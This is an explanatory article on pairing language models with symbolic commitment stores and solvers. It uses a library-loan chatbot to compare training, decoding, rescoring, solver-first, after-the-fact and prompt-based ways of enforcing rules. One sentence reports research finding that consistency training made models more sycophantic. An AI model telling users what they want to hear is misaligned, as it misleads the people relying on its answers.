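# Pairing a language model with a symbolic store of commitments and rules

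## What a commitment store is and what the solver does

A language model can work with a separate, readable record of what it has asserted and the rules those assertions must obey. The record sits outside the neural network in a formal notation, and a second program, the solver, uses exact methods to check each new answer against it. Researchers usually call this neurosymbolic or solver-augmented reasoning. It draws on formal logic and the philosophy of argument, and its purpose is to keep a system from contradicting what it told a user earlier. It is less clear whether it achieves this. Even when the record contains no contradictions, the system can translate a sentence into the notation wrongly, refuse to answer, contradict itself in text that nobody recorded, or repeat the same error consistently.

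### Why answers clash

Part of the explanation lies in training. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that the standard training objectives score each input separately. In supervised training, developers adjust the model's parameters θ to maximise

Σ log p_θ(y | x)

over pairs of an input x and a wanted output y. No term in that sum compares the answer to one question with the answer to another. Consistency can still emerge from enough varied data, as Pres and colleagues grant, but the objective does not reward it directly. Within one conversation the model does have its own earlier answers in front of it. That helps less than one might hope, because conditioning on old answers can also carry an early mistake forward, a risk noted by Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*.

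*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) tests models on 350 families of questions. Each family has a base question and four rewordings, such as a double negation, whose right answers follow from the answer to the base question. In April 2026, GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but got all five versions right in only 60.3% of families. The reasoning model o4-mini did so in 96.9%, so the weakness varies widely between models. A model can also fail a family without contradicting itself, because an answer that withholds a yes or no counts as wrong when the question has a definite answer. With its reasoning effort turned up, GPT-5.4 wrongly answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions about "all" and "some".

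### Ana and the overdue book

Here, a commitment is a statement that the system has asserted or accepted and must stand by in later answers. The commitment store, or the store, is the explicit record of these commitments and the rules that connect them. Its smallest parts are atoms, which are statements that can be true or false and that the notation does not divide further.

Take a library with a chatbot and a member, Ana. Two atoms are enough to begin with: overdue(ana), "Ana has an overdue book", and may_borrow(ana), "Ana may borrow today". The library has one rule:

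overdue(x) → ¬may_borrow(x)

The arrow stands for "if … then", ¬ for "not", and x for any member. The chatbot first tells a librarian that Ana has an overdue book. Later the librarian asks whether Ana may borrow today, and the chatbot answers yes. With Ana in place of x, the three formulas are overdue(ana) from the first answer, the rule overdue(ana) → ¬may_borrow(ana), and may_borrow(ana) from the second answer. Each of the two atoms can be true or false, so there are only four possible situations to check.

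| overdue(ana) | may_borrow(ana) | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | the rule |
| true | false | the second answer |
| false | true | the first answer |
| false | false | both answers |

A set of formulas is satisfiable if at least one situation makes all of them true. No row of the table makes all three formulas true, so together they are unsatisfiable. But each of the top three rows breaks only one formula, so dropping any one of the three leaves a satisfiable set. If the store also held five hundred facts about opening hours, a solver could still return just these three formulas as an unsatisfiable core, a subset that is contradictory by itself.

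Logic alone doesn't determine which statement to drop. Ana may have returned the book since the first answer, the second answer may be a mistake, or the rule may have an unwritten exception, say for library staff. Choosing between these repairs takes information from outside the formulas, such as a date or a judgement about which source deserves more trust.

The other notion a solver works with is entailment. The store entails a claim when the claim is true in every situation in which the store is true. Suppose the store holds only the first answer and the rule. The second row is then the only one left, and the store entails ¬may_borrow(ana). A solver can find this out with the satisfiability test it already has: it adds the opposite of the claim to the store, and if the result is unsatisfiable, the store entails the claim. Testing both the claim and its opposite sorts new statements into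 those the store entails, those it contradicts and those it leaves open. Salla and colleagues have their models choose among the same three labels (they call the last "unknown"), and they write the state of the record after t answers as

B_t = φ(P) ∧ ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ ψ_t

where φ(P) is the formal version of the starting premises, ψ₁ to ψ_t are the formulas for the successive answers, and ∧ means "and". A contradiction enters at the step where B_{t−1} is satisfiable and B_t is not. For Ana that is the second answer.

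Catching a contradiction there matters in practice because a contradictory store entails every claim. A claim follows from the store if it is true in every situation in which the store is true, and when there are no such situations, every claim meets that condition. The store then entails both that Ana may borrow and that she may not. Some weaker logics avoid this. *Inconsistent Commitments and Commitment to Inconsistencies* (Krabbe, 1990) uses one of them, Minimal Logic, to argue that a debater can hold both P and not-P without having to assert and deny everything. Ordinary SAT and SMT solvers, however, use classical logic.

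### Families of solver

No program can test every formula of predicate logic, the full logic of "all" and "some", for consistency. Krabbe notes this limit and concludes that the rules of a debate cannot forbid every inconsistency. People who build stores avoid the limit by using a more restricted language. A library has a finite list of members, so the rule about x becomes one plain formula per member, and Salla and colleagues treat their policy rules in the same way. How restricted the language can be depends on what the rules have to express.

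| Family | What it computes | A use in the library |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all formulas | finding that Ana's two answers clash with the rule |
| Weighted MaxSAT | the assignment with the lowest total penalty for broken formulas | picking which of the three formulas to give up |
| SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) | the same as SAT, with arithmetic added | applying "no loans to anyone who owes over €5" to a book 30 days late at €0.20 a day |
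| Horn rules, Datalog | everything that follows from the facts when if-then rules run forward | deriving blocked(ana) from overdue(ana) |
| Answer set programming | sets of conclusions under rules that allow exceptions | letting every member borrow unless something blocks her |

Weighted MaxSAT chooses which formulas to drop by minimizing the total weight given up. If the rule has a weight of 1.0, the first answer 0.9 and the second 0.6, the solver drops the second answer. If the two answers' weights are swapped, it drops the first. The solver's arithmetic is exact in both cases, so the quality of the choice depends on where the weights come from. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) took them from the model's own confidence in its answers.

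SMT solvers handle numbers and dates well but struggle with vague wording. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026) describes a hybrid in which a logical solver proposes values and a language model then searches for text that meets constraints written in ordinary language. Because the model judges whether the text meets those constraints, that part of the process is no longer exact.

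Answer set programming differs from the others in the table in what "not" means. In a rule such as "a member may borrow if she is not blocked", it means that the program cannot derive that she is blocked. A new fact can therefore cancel an old conclusion, so Ana may borrow until overdue(ana) is added. In SAT and SMT, a new formula never cancels an entailment. An answer set program can also have several rival sets of conclusions. A skeptical reading accepts only what holds in all of them, while a credulous reading accepts whatever holds in at least one. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tested whether language models can follow the reading that a user specifies. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made no mistakes on the main test set, but two open models scored 23 and 25 out of 30 under the skeptical reading and only 3 and 2 on the same programs under the credulous one. Whoever sets up a store with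 exceptions should choose the reading in advance and let the solver apply it.

### Commitment is not belief

The philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed in *Fallacies* (1970) that a speaker who has to stay consistent needs a store of previous statements, and must be able to add each new statement to it without inconsistency. Douglas Walton quotes the passage in *A dialogue model of belief*. The stores, in Hamblin's words, "keep a running tally of a person's commitments", which need not match what the person believes. *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System* (Walton, 2011) repeats Hamblin's 1971 definition, under which speakers are committed to what they state, what they agree to, and whatever clearly follows from either.

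The dialogue systems in this tradition are small games with explicit rules. In one from Walton's *A dialogue model of belief*, making a statement adds it to the speaker's store, and saying "no commitment" removes it. But the speaker may not withdraw a statement once the other party has shown that it follows immediately from the speaker's earlier commitments. So the chatbot could not withdraw "Ana may not borrow" while keeping both the rule and the statement about the overdue book. Hamblin's own system also has a move called "Resolve", which one party can use to ask the other, who has committed to both A and not-A, where they stand. A system is in much the same position when its solver returns an unsatisfiable core.

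In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), Walton and Erik Krabbe examine when arguers must stand by their commitments and when they may retract them. They also allow for unspoken commitments. Walton's *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* (1993) describes a "dark side" of the store, which the other party can only infer by presumption. A solver cannot check such a presumption unless someone encodes it in the store.

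The main appeal of commitments for language models is that they are public. Anyone can read in a transcript what a model said. It is much harder to establish what the model "believes", if the word applies at all, and this can differ from what it said. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a game of twenty questions in which the model secretly picks an object and answers yes or no. The model may give contradictory answers. It may also drift from one object to another while its answers remain consistent, and a store of the answers would not reveal the change.

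A solver can pass a sentence that nobody can sensibly assert, such as the philosopher G. E. Moore's famous example, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The sentence is consistent because it can be raining without the speaker believing it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, attribute the clash to the act of asserting, by which a speaker vouches for a belief. A commitment store can record a proposition without anyone vouching for a belief in it. It is closer to the "common ground" in Robert Stalnaker's model of conversation, where participants must accept a proposition for the purposes of the talk but need not believe it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

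A commitment store does not require a solver. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), claims and concessions add to a debater's commitments and retractions remove them, much as in Hamblin's games, but a language model updates the store. For instance, it decides whether a new utterance is "semantically similar" to one already in the store. This takes less work than translating utterances into logic, but it exposes the store to the same kind of unreliable judgement it should guard against.

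### Consistent, true, supported, complete

A store that passes the solver's test can still be full of errors. A store is consistent if all its entries can be true at once, and true if all of them are true. It has support if each entry can be traced to a source, such as the library's loan records. It is complete for a given list of questions if it settles every one of them. A solver can test consistency and completeness from the formulas alone, but someone has to check truth and support against the library itself.

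Suppose Ana returned her book this morning and the clerk has not yet scanned it. The store contains overdue(ana) and entails that she may not borrow. The store is consistent and the loan records support the entry, but the entry is false. If the chatbot correctly guessed that Ben has no overdue books, without looking anything up, that entry would be true but unsupported. The library's rule would still not settle whether Ben may borrow, because it covers only members with an overdue book. Consistency also doesn't make a store useful, since an empty store is consistent.

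A consistent store can still contain any number of falsehoods, although a contradictory one must contain at least one. As *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) puts it, "a false statement may be internally coherent". For this reason, Pres and colleagues, who want developers to train for consistency, keep an ordinary accuracy term in the objective. Without it, a model could score perfectly by giving the same answer to every question. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear.

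According to McMaster University course notes on his book, Hamblin considered three standards for the premises of an argument: that they are true, that the arguer knows them to be true, or that the parties accept them. He chose acceptance because in practice people count an argument as good when it starts from accepted premises and proceeds in an accepted way. One participant quoted in the notes objects that acceptance is too weak and that rational acceptability would be better. This objection matters for a store attached to a language model. If the system accepts whatever the model outputs first, and that output contains a mistake, the solver will reject later corrections that conflict with it.

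### The loop

In use, the parts form a loop, and each turn of it has six steps.

1. Translate. A model or a person turns "Ana has an overdue book" into overdue(ana). The research literature calls this autoformalization. The solver works only on the formula, so a wrong translation passes straight through to the later steps.
2. Admit. A person or a program decides whether the translated fact or rule may enter the store, for example by comparing it with the loan records.
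3. Check. The solver tests whether a new answer fits what the store already holds. "Ana may borrow today" does not.
4. Resolve. The system drops or changes one of the clashing formulas, puts the question to a person, or abstains, which means that it withholds an answer.
5. Update. When Ana brings the book back, the system retracts overdue(ana) together with whatever rested on it alone, a problem that truth maintenance and belief revision theory took up long before language models. To do this it needs the provenance of each entry, a record of where the entry came from and which other entries it depends on.
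6. Audit. Someone reads the store, compares it with the library, and tests whether the chatbot's answers change when the store does.

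## Choosing where rules act on the language model

The loop just described checks an answer after the model has given it. Developers can also apply rules while they train the model, before it answers, or while it generates text, or they can put the rules in the prompt. These methods differ in what they guarantee, the resources they need, and how much work it takes to change a rule. The last difference matters to a library that revises its lending policy every spring.

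### In training

A developer can teach a model a rule by adding a penalty to the training objective. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, defined the best-known penalty of this kind, the semantic loss. Suppose a network has several yes-or-no outputs, gives output i the probability p_i of being true, and should obey a rule α. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

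L(α, p) = −log Σ_{x ⊨ α} [ ∏_{i true in x} p_i · ∏_{i false in x} (1 − p_i) ]

The sum covers every situation x in which the rule holds. Multiplying the probabilities treats the outputs as independent, so the sum is the probability that outputs drawn at random satisfy the rule.

Suppose a model gives probability 0.9 to "a daffodil is a plant" and 0.6 to "a daffodil is a vertebrate", under the rule that nothing is both. Both are true with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the outputs satisfy the rule with probability 0.46, and the loss is −ln 0.46 ≈ 0.78. Training reduces the loss by lowering both probabilities. The slope of the loss is 0.6/0.46 ≈ 1.30 for the first and 0.9/0.46 ≈ 1.96 for the second, so training pushes harder against the false claim. This happens only because the true claim started with the higher probability. If the model had given 0.6 to "plant" and 0.9 to "vertebrate",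 the same rule would have pushed harder against the true claim. A developer can prevent this by adding the known fact to the rule. With the rule "a daffodil is a plant, and nothing is both", the loss reaches zero only when the model gives the first claim probability 1 and the second probability 0.

Equivalent ways of writing a rule produce the same loss, whereas penalties based on fuzzy logic can differ. The loss is hard to compute because it is a sum over possible situations, and their number doubles with each new output. Developers handle this by compiling each rule into a circuit that shares the repeated parts of the calculation.

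In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) applied the semantic loss to language models and called the resulting models LoCo-LMs. They asked the model questions such as "Is a daffodil a flower?" and used the probability of "yes" as p_i. Compiling a rule and computing its loss took 2.5 milliseconds. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on facts and rules from the BeliefBank data and then tested three kinds of rule. Implication requires a model that accepts "an albatross is a bird" to also accept "an albatross is an animal". Reverse implication requires a model that accepts "an albatross is not an animal" to also accept "an albatross is not a bird". Negation requires opposite answers to a statement and its denial.

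| Fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B | Implication | Reverse implication | Negation | Average of six scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| facts, no rules | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| negation rules | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| implication rules | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| both kinds of rule | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The average also includes factual accuracy and two measures of agreement with the model's own answers. On that average, the 7B model trained on both kinds of rule beat Llama 2 70B, which had no such training and scored 0.55.

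The gains on rules outside the training set are uneven. Training on negation alone raised the score on reverse implication from 0.47 to 0.72. Training on implication alone nearly perfected implication but reduced the negation score to 0.01, which means the model gave a statement and its denial the same answer about 99 times in 100. The model trained on both did well on reverse implication without training on it directly, but this is a mild test of generalization because reverse implication follows logically from the other two. In a harder test, Calanzone and colleagues trained on rules about six broad categories, such as "mammal" and "boat", and tested 432 narrower ones. The average score rose from 0.53 to 0.65, but reverse implication fell from 0.84 to 0.59. They advise training on the kinds of rule the application will need and, when in doubt, on all of them together.

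Rules in the loss function add no computation when the trained model answers a question. However, *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) warns that a network's outputs may not satisfy those rules after training. The method also needs the rules in advance and assumes that they are correct. If the library drops a rule, someone has to fine-tune the model again. This makes the method unsuitable for facts like overdue(ana), which can change within hours.

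A stricter design builds the rule into the network's output. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a layer that sets the probability of every forbidden combination to zero and rescales the others. For the daffodil, it removes "both" and divides the other three probabilities by 0.46, so "plant, not vertebrate" rises from 0.36 to 0.78. No output can then break the rule. But if the rule wrongly excludes a correct combination, the network can never predict that combination, whereas the semantic loss would only have biased the network against it.

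This layer needs a fixed list of yes-or-no outputs, but a chatbot writes free text, in which each word depends on the words before it. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023) extends the penalty to such models by approximating the probability of satisfying the rule around one sampled text. This made GPT-2's output less toxic, but like the original penalty, it applies only during training and doesn't guarantee that the trained model will follow the rule.

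### In decoding

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. Constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break a rule and rescales the probabilities of the rest. It is the usual way to get valid JSON or one of a fixed set of labels from a model, and for such purposes it does guarantee that the output is valid. According to *Projectional Decoding* (2026), the extra computing time is now small, and in some cases negligible.

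Filtering a language model's output can change which answer it gives. Suppose a library's software accepts only two replies from its chatbot, "Ana may borrow today" and "No loan for Ana today". Without a filter, the model starts with "Ana" 80% of the time, but it nearly always continues with "has an overdue book" and only 1% of the time with "may borrow today". The other 20% of the time, it starts with "No" and completes the refusal. The two permitted replies therefore have probabilities of 0.008 and 0.2, so refusal is 25 times as likely as approval. A token-by-token filter allows "Ana" because one permitted reply starts that way, then removes every continuation except "may", so the chatbot grants the loan 80% of the time.

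*AdapTrack* (2025) states that a better method should keep the ratio between the probabilities of any two permitted texts the same as it was without the constraint. One way to get closer to this goal is to look ahead. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Ctrl-G, which trains a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model, to imitate the language model. Ctrl-G uses the simpler model to calculate, for each candidate token, how likely the finished text is to satisfy the rule. The rule is written as a finite automaton, a small machine that reads a text token by token and accepts or rejects it. With Ctrl-G, a model of 7 billion parameters beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at inserting text under logical constraints. Developers train the hidden Markov model once for each language model and can then change the rules without retraining it. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained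 Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) extends this approach to nondeterministic automata, which can express some rules much more compactly.

An automaton over tokens controls wording, so it can ban the phrase "Ana may borrow", but the chatbot can still give the same permission by writing "go ahead and take it home". *Meta-Ctrl* (2026), which builds on Ctrl-G, found the same limit in plans for robots and other embodied agents. With the syntax constrained, every output was a well-formed sequence of actions, but a plan could still have the agent put an object down before picking it up. *Meta-Ctrl* therefore adds a second automaton over whole actions, which covers preconditions and order. Decoding can enforce these semantic constraints because the actions come from a known list. Open text is harder, and *AGDecode* (2026) describes semantic constraints in general as much more complex and time-consuming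 than syntactic ones.

The effect of a constraint also depends on which part of the output it applies to. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports that constraining only the final answer generally helps when the prompt, the output format and the model's reasoning are held fixed. Constraining the reasoning helps only if the rule also meets a condition on which lines of reasoning it allows.

Rules can also act on whole candidate answers. In NeSyS, which Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling*, built to predict what happens next in text-based environments, each rule is a short Python function that scores a candidate. The system adds up the scores e_ij of the rules j for candidate i, using learned weights w_j, and adjusts the language model's probability p_i:

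p̃_i = p_i · exp(γ Σ_j w_j e_ij), with γ = 1 + max log p − min log p

The candidate with the highest adjusted value wins. Suppose the model gives "Ana may borrow" 0.8 and "Ana may not borrow" 0.2, and a rule with a weight of 1 gives the first a score of −1. Then γ = 1 + ln 4 ≈ 2.39, the first candidate drops to about 0.07, and the second wins. This choice of γ ensures that a candidate with a full penalty of −1 always loses to one with no penalty. If the rule's weight were halved, the first candidate would still win, with 0.24 against 0.2. The system cannot choose a correct answer that is missing from the candidates, and if all of them break the rule equally, the one to which the model gave the highest value wins.

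Zhao and colleagues call the penalty soft for this reason, but it worked well. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Llama 3.2 1B predicted the next state correctly 22.2% of the time alone and 80.9% with the rules. The rules alone reached 83.4%, so combining them with the weak model slightly lowered accuracy. GPT-5-mini had written the rules offline from the small model's errors, and Zhao and colleagues kept only those that improved accuracy on a development set. Replacing a rule takes no retraining, though someone should then recalibrate the weights.

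### Before the answer

A system can have the model translate the question and let the solver answer it, instead of steering the model's answer. Two systems from 2023, Logic-LM and LINC, established this design. The survey *Bridging the Gap* (2024) divides Logic-LM's work into three stages: the model turns the problem into formulas, the solver reasons with them, and the system puts the result into words. If the solver reports a syntax error, the model uses the error message to correct the formulas. LINC has the model produce several translations and takes a majority vote over the solver's results. For Ana, the model would write the fact overdue(ana), the lending rule and the query may_borrow(ana), and the solver would return "no".

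A sound solver guarantees that the answer follows from the formulas, but not that the formulas match the question, and in the early systems they often did not. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on AR-LSAT, a set of puzzles from the American law school admission test. With GPT-4 as translator, Logic-LM solved 19.6% of them, while GPT-4 answering directly solved 33.3%. Only 32.6% of Logic-LM's formal programs ran, and 60% of those gave the right answer.

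Later work has mostly fixed the first problem. *NL2LOGIC* (2026) replaces Logic-LM's translator with one that builds each formula piece by piece from a syntax tree. On two other benchmarks, this raised the share of runnable translations from 1–94%, depending on the model, to about 99% for all 13 models.

Errors of meaning are harder to catch because the program still runs. *Draft-and-Prune* has the model write up to 20 different plans for formalizing a puzzle, turns each into a program, and discards every program under which no answer option, or more than one, comes out as correct. It then takes a vote among the remaining programs' answers. This raised GPT-4 to 78.4% on AR-LSAT, compared with 45.1% for the same procedure without discarding. The filter works because an exam question has exactly one right option. A library can't rely on that, because if its records leave open whether Ben may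 borrow, a faithful translation should return neither yes nor no, and the filter would discard it.

An experiment in *Operability as Structural Grounding*, by Gasparro and Ciancarini, shows that the solver contributes substantially to the results in this design. Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 30 scheduling problems under three conditions. It solved 23% when reasoning in prose, and 13% when it wrote rules for an answer set solver but had to work out the result itself. It solved 97% when the solver ran the rules and the model had up to three attempts to correct them. Only 47% of the encodings were valid on the first attempt. The failures were all errors of meaning, in which the model had left out part of the condition that no machine does two jobs at once. The solver's feedback exposed the omission because the resulting schedule visibly broke a constraint, but a missing exception in a lending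 rule might produce no visible error.

The guarantee is weaker still when the model also supplies the premises. *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes a system in which the model generates the relevant facts, translates them and passes them to the solver. If one of those facts is wrong, the solver will reason correctly from it to a wrong answer. A commitment store should have an advantage here because its facts have gone through admission. Some designs, such as *CPUNeSy* (2026), control what the model may write into the symbolic part.

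Rules are easy to change with this coupling, because they are input to the solver. The drawbacks are that every question needs at least one translation and that the solver cannot answer questions the formal language cannot express. In such cases, Logic-LM can fall back on ordinary step-by-step reasoning by the model, which raises its AR-LSAT score with GPT-4 from 19.6% to 43.0%, but the fallback answers carry no guarantee. The hybrid in *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* can also handle documents that are only partly formal, because a language model judges the informal parts. It improved both accuracy and coverage on content moderation and legal tasks.

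### After the answer

The loop described earlier uses the opposite order. The model answers in ordinary language, and then the solver checks the claims extracted from its reply. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks work this way.

When the solver only checks the model's answer, a mistranslation causes a false alarm or a missed contradiction but doesn't change the answer, as it can when the solver produces it. A store used only for checking can also be far less complete, because a reply that it neither entails nor contradicts can still pass, labeled as such. For example, the library's chatbot can recommend a novel even if no one has written formal rules about literary taste.

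A consistency check covers only the statements it is given. ConCoRD, a system from 2022, collects a model's answers to a group of related questions, uses a second model to find the relations between them, and has a MaxSAT solver flip answers to make the group as consistent as possible. As Calanzone and colleagues point out, such systems can ensure consistency among the facts within one call to the solver, but not for the same facts across different calls. The solver may keep "Ana has an overdue book" in one call and reject it in another that includes different answers. A persistent store prevents this if every check includes the earlier commitments that bear on the new answer.

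The solver adds time to each reply. On the BeliefBank test, ConCoRD took 3,669 seconds, while the LoCo-LM version of the same base model took 2,405. When an answer fails the check, the system must generate another, ask a person or withhold the reply. Editing a rule in the store changes it from the next check onward.

### Through the prompt

The simplest method is to show the model the relevant commitments and rules and tell it to respect them. *BeliefBank* used a version of this when it fed earlier beliefs back to the model as context. This method needs no solver or formal notation, and a new rule takes effect as soon as it is in the prompt.

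A language model can ignore rules written in its prompt. Zhao and colleagues compared their rescoring method, which applies rules as scores, with WALL-E, which puts learned rules into the prompt as text. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, Llama 3.2 1B scored 32.3% without rules, 38.3% with rules in the prompt and 48.8% with rescoring. On WebShop, rules in the prompt made almost no difference (22.1% against 22.2%), while rescoring added nearly 59 percentage points. Qwen3 4B gained less than Llama from rules in the prompt on ScienceWorld, going from 46.9% to 50.8%. After fine-tuning, it scored slightly lower with them than without them (68.1% against 68.5%).

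Zhao and colleagues suspect that small or heavily fine-tuned models tend to ignore rules in the prompt. Larger models probably follow them better, but the experiment did not test this. It also compared two systems that learn rules in different ways, so not all of the gap is due to the prompt. A second baseline helps isolate the prompt's effect by running the rules as code and putting only the results in the prompt. With this baseline, the 1B model averaged 49.0% across three environments, compared with 82.7% when the rules acted directly on the scores. So even a correct result can have little effect if the model can ignore it.

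### Matching the coupling to the job

| Where the rule acts | What it guarantees | Main cost | Changing a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training (semantic loss, LoCo-LMs) | nothing for a single answer | fine-tuning, with no extra cost per answer | fine-tune again |
| Decoding (Ctrl-G, *Meta-Ctrl*) | the form or wording that the automaton describes | writing the automaton; possible distortion of the answer | replace the automaton |
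| Rescoring (NeSyS) | nothing absolute; a strong push against rule-breaking candidates | several candidates per answer | edit the code, recalibrate the weights |
| Before the answer (Logic-LM, LINC, *Draft-and-Prune*) | the answer follows from the formulas | one or many translations per question | edit the solver's input |
| After the answer (ConCoRD, a checked store) | the extracted claims fit the store, as translated | translation and solving per answer; rejected replies | edit the store |
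| Prompt (WALL-E) | nothing | a longer prompt | edit the text |

The benefit of translating a puzzle for a solver before answering depends largely on how well the model reasons without help. Ni and colleagues also ran *Draft-and-Prune* with newer models on AR-LSAT. Using the solver raised the score of GLM-4-plus from 49.1% to 80.0%, and that of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, from 83.0% to 93.8%. Kimi-K2.5 scored 95.7% by itself and 95.4% with the solver. The solver versions used ten translations per puzzle against a single chain of reasoning, so the comparison favours the solver if anything. Kimi-K2.5 dates from early 2026, and later models are unlikely to need a solver for puzzles of this length.

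Long calculations that must be exact are a partial exception. Gasparro and Ciancarini gave two reasoning models ten mazes with keys and locked doors. Working in prose, Gemini 3 Flash solved all ten, but its paths were on average 30% longer than the shortest possible, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved eight. When asked to write a search algorithm and trace it without running it, Claude used up its limit of 32,000 tokens every time without answering. With a Python interpreter running the code, both models found the shortest path in every maze. The samples are tiny, and an interpreter is not a logic solver, but both tools can exactly execute a procedure that the model can write correctly.

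Small models can gain a great deal from a solver on some problems. Ramírez and Alvarez (2026), in *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models*, ran Qwen3 4B on a consumer computer and had it put items in order from a list of constraints. Having the model translate the constraints once and passing them to a solver gave 98.3% accuracy on 120 generated problems, compared with 70.0% for a vote over five sampled answers. However, Phi-4-mini failed badly at translating constraints about types of item, and Qwen did well enough on the same kind of problem by answering directly that the solver was not worth using. Ramírez and Alvarez add that when the formal language cannot express what the question means, the solver may "make the answer look more rigorous without making it more correct".

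Training on rules makes sense for stable general knowledge, such as what kinds of thing are animals, when a developer controls the model's parameters and expects so many questions that checking each one would take a lot of computation. Constrained decoding suits replies that another program must read. The developer should let the model reason freely first, constrain only the final answer, and check for reversals like the one in Ana's refusal. Rescoring is possible whenever the system can list the possible answers, and it seems most useful with small models that follow instructions poorly.

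The choice between solving before the answer and checking after it depends mostly on how much of the subject someone has formalized. Whether a member may borrow depends on a few inputs and written rules, so the library can let the solver decide. This is useful even if the model would nearly always get it right, because the same formulas then lead to the same decision every time and a member who complains can see which rule applied. For everything else the chatbot writes, checking afterwards is the only one of these couplings that can compare free text with commitments made a minute ago. Putting those commitments in the prompt as well takes little extra work and should reduce the number of replies that the check rejects, but it cannot replace the check because the model can still contradict them.

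## Encoding commitments and writing the rules

The solver can compare a reply with earlier commitments only if both are in the same notation, which someone has to design. Mistakes at this stage are hard to find later, because the solver cannot detect a distinction that the notation leaves out.

### Sentences or typed atoms

The simplest store is a list of sentences, but then a language model has to judge whether "Ana still hasn't brought back the atlas" repeats "Ana has an overdue book". If the store instead holds atoms such as overdue(ana), a program can check whether two of them match, but someone has to choose the atoms in advance.

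Types restrict what kind of thing may fill each place in an atom. If overdue takes a member, software can reject overdue(tuesday) before it reaches the solver. A well-typed atom can still have the wrong meaning. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a musician's web app whose policy reads "Band members may download any track". One encoding gives each user a role and tests whether it equals "band member". This passes the type check, but it lets members of one band download another band's tracks. No later check can catch this error, because every later check uses the same vocabulary. A better encoding links each track to an album, each album to a band and each band to its members. Similarly, the library's atom may_borrow(ana) has no place for the book, so no rule can treat reference works differently.

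A policy with a broad vocabulary can express more requests but decide more of them incorrectly. Vatsa and colleagues had a model write access rules for iTrust, a medical records system, in Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services. When the model wrote the policy directly, it chose generic resources and broad actions. That policy could express 189 of 208 test requests but decided only 51 of those correctly. With AutoCedar, in which a person or a second model approves each atom separately, the policy could express 181 and decided 179 of those correctly. AutoCedar also checks the finished policy, so vocabulary doesn't account for the whole difference.

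The opposite mistake is to have two atoms for one thing. LEDGER, a memory system for AI agents (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026), gives the model the existing names and an instruction to reuse them, but "inventory" and "inventory-service" can still end up as separate properties. If the library's store has both overdue and late_return, it can hold overdue(ana) and ¬late_return(ana) and still pass every consistency check. Once somebody notices the duplication, a rule that makes the two equivalent fixes it.

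### True, false or not committed

The chatbot has not told anyone whether Ben has an overdue book. If the store enters ¬overdue(ben) by default, it records a commitment the chatbot never made. Treating whatever is missing as false (the closed-world assumption) suits a complete loan register but not a record of conversations.

In 1977, the logician Nuel Belnap designed a logic for a question-answering computer whose database might contain contradictions or lack information on a topic, according to *On Universally Free First-Order Extensions of Belnap-Dunn's Four-Valued Logic* (2024). Each statement in his logic has one of four values. *On Many-logic modal structures and information-based logics* (2026) explains these values by the information the computer holds: only that the statement is true, only that it is false, both, or neither.

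A store can represent "not committed" without a new logic. The designer leaves out both overdue(ben) and its denial, and the solver then finds that the store entails neither. Representing a commitment to both a statement and its denial takes more work, because a classical store that contains both entails every statement and is therefore useless. The designer can instead split overdue(ana) into two atoms, told_overdue(ana) and told_not_overdue(ana), which can both be true, and add a separate check that reports when they are. This doubles the number of atoms.

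Recording why there is no answer also helps. LEDGER keeps a value as disputed if a less trusted source contradicts the current one, and as unconfirmed if only an untrusted source has given it. When a user has a fact deleted, LEDGER keeps a marker without the value. It never retrieves any of these records as facts, but it can show the user whether the information was deleted or is unconfirmed.

### Hard rules or weighted ones

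A hard rule must hold in every situation the solver considers, while breaking a weighted rule only adds to a total penalty. Suppose the loan register establishes that Ana has an overdue book, the lending rule has a weight of 1.0, and the chatbot has told Ana in two separate conversations that she may borrow. If each answer has a weight of 0.6, giving up both answers adds a penalty of 1.2, while giving up the rule adds 1.0. The solver therefore drops the rule, and the chatbot's repeated mistake overrides the library's policy.

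Written policy should therefore be encoded as hard rules. Weights suit doubtful facts and rough generalizations, such as "a member who has just paid a fine has returned the book". Hard rules have a risk too, because nothing can outweigh a rule that is wrong.

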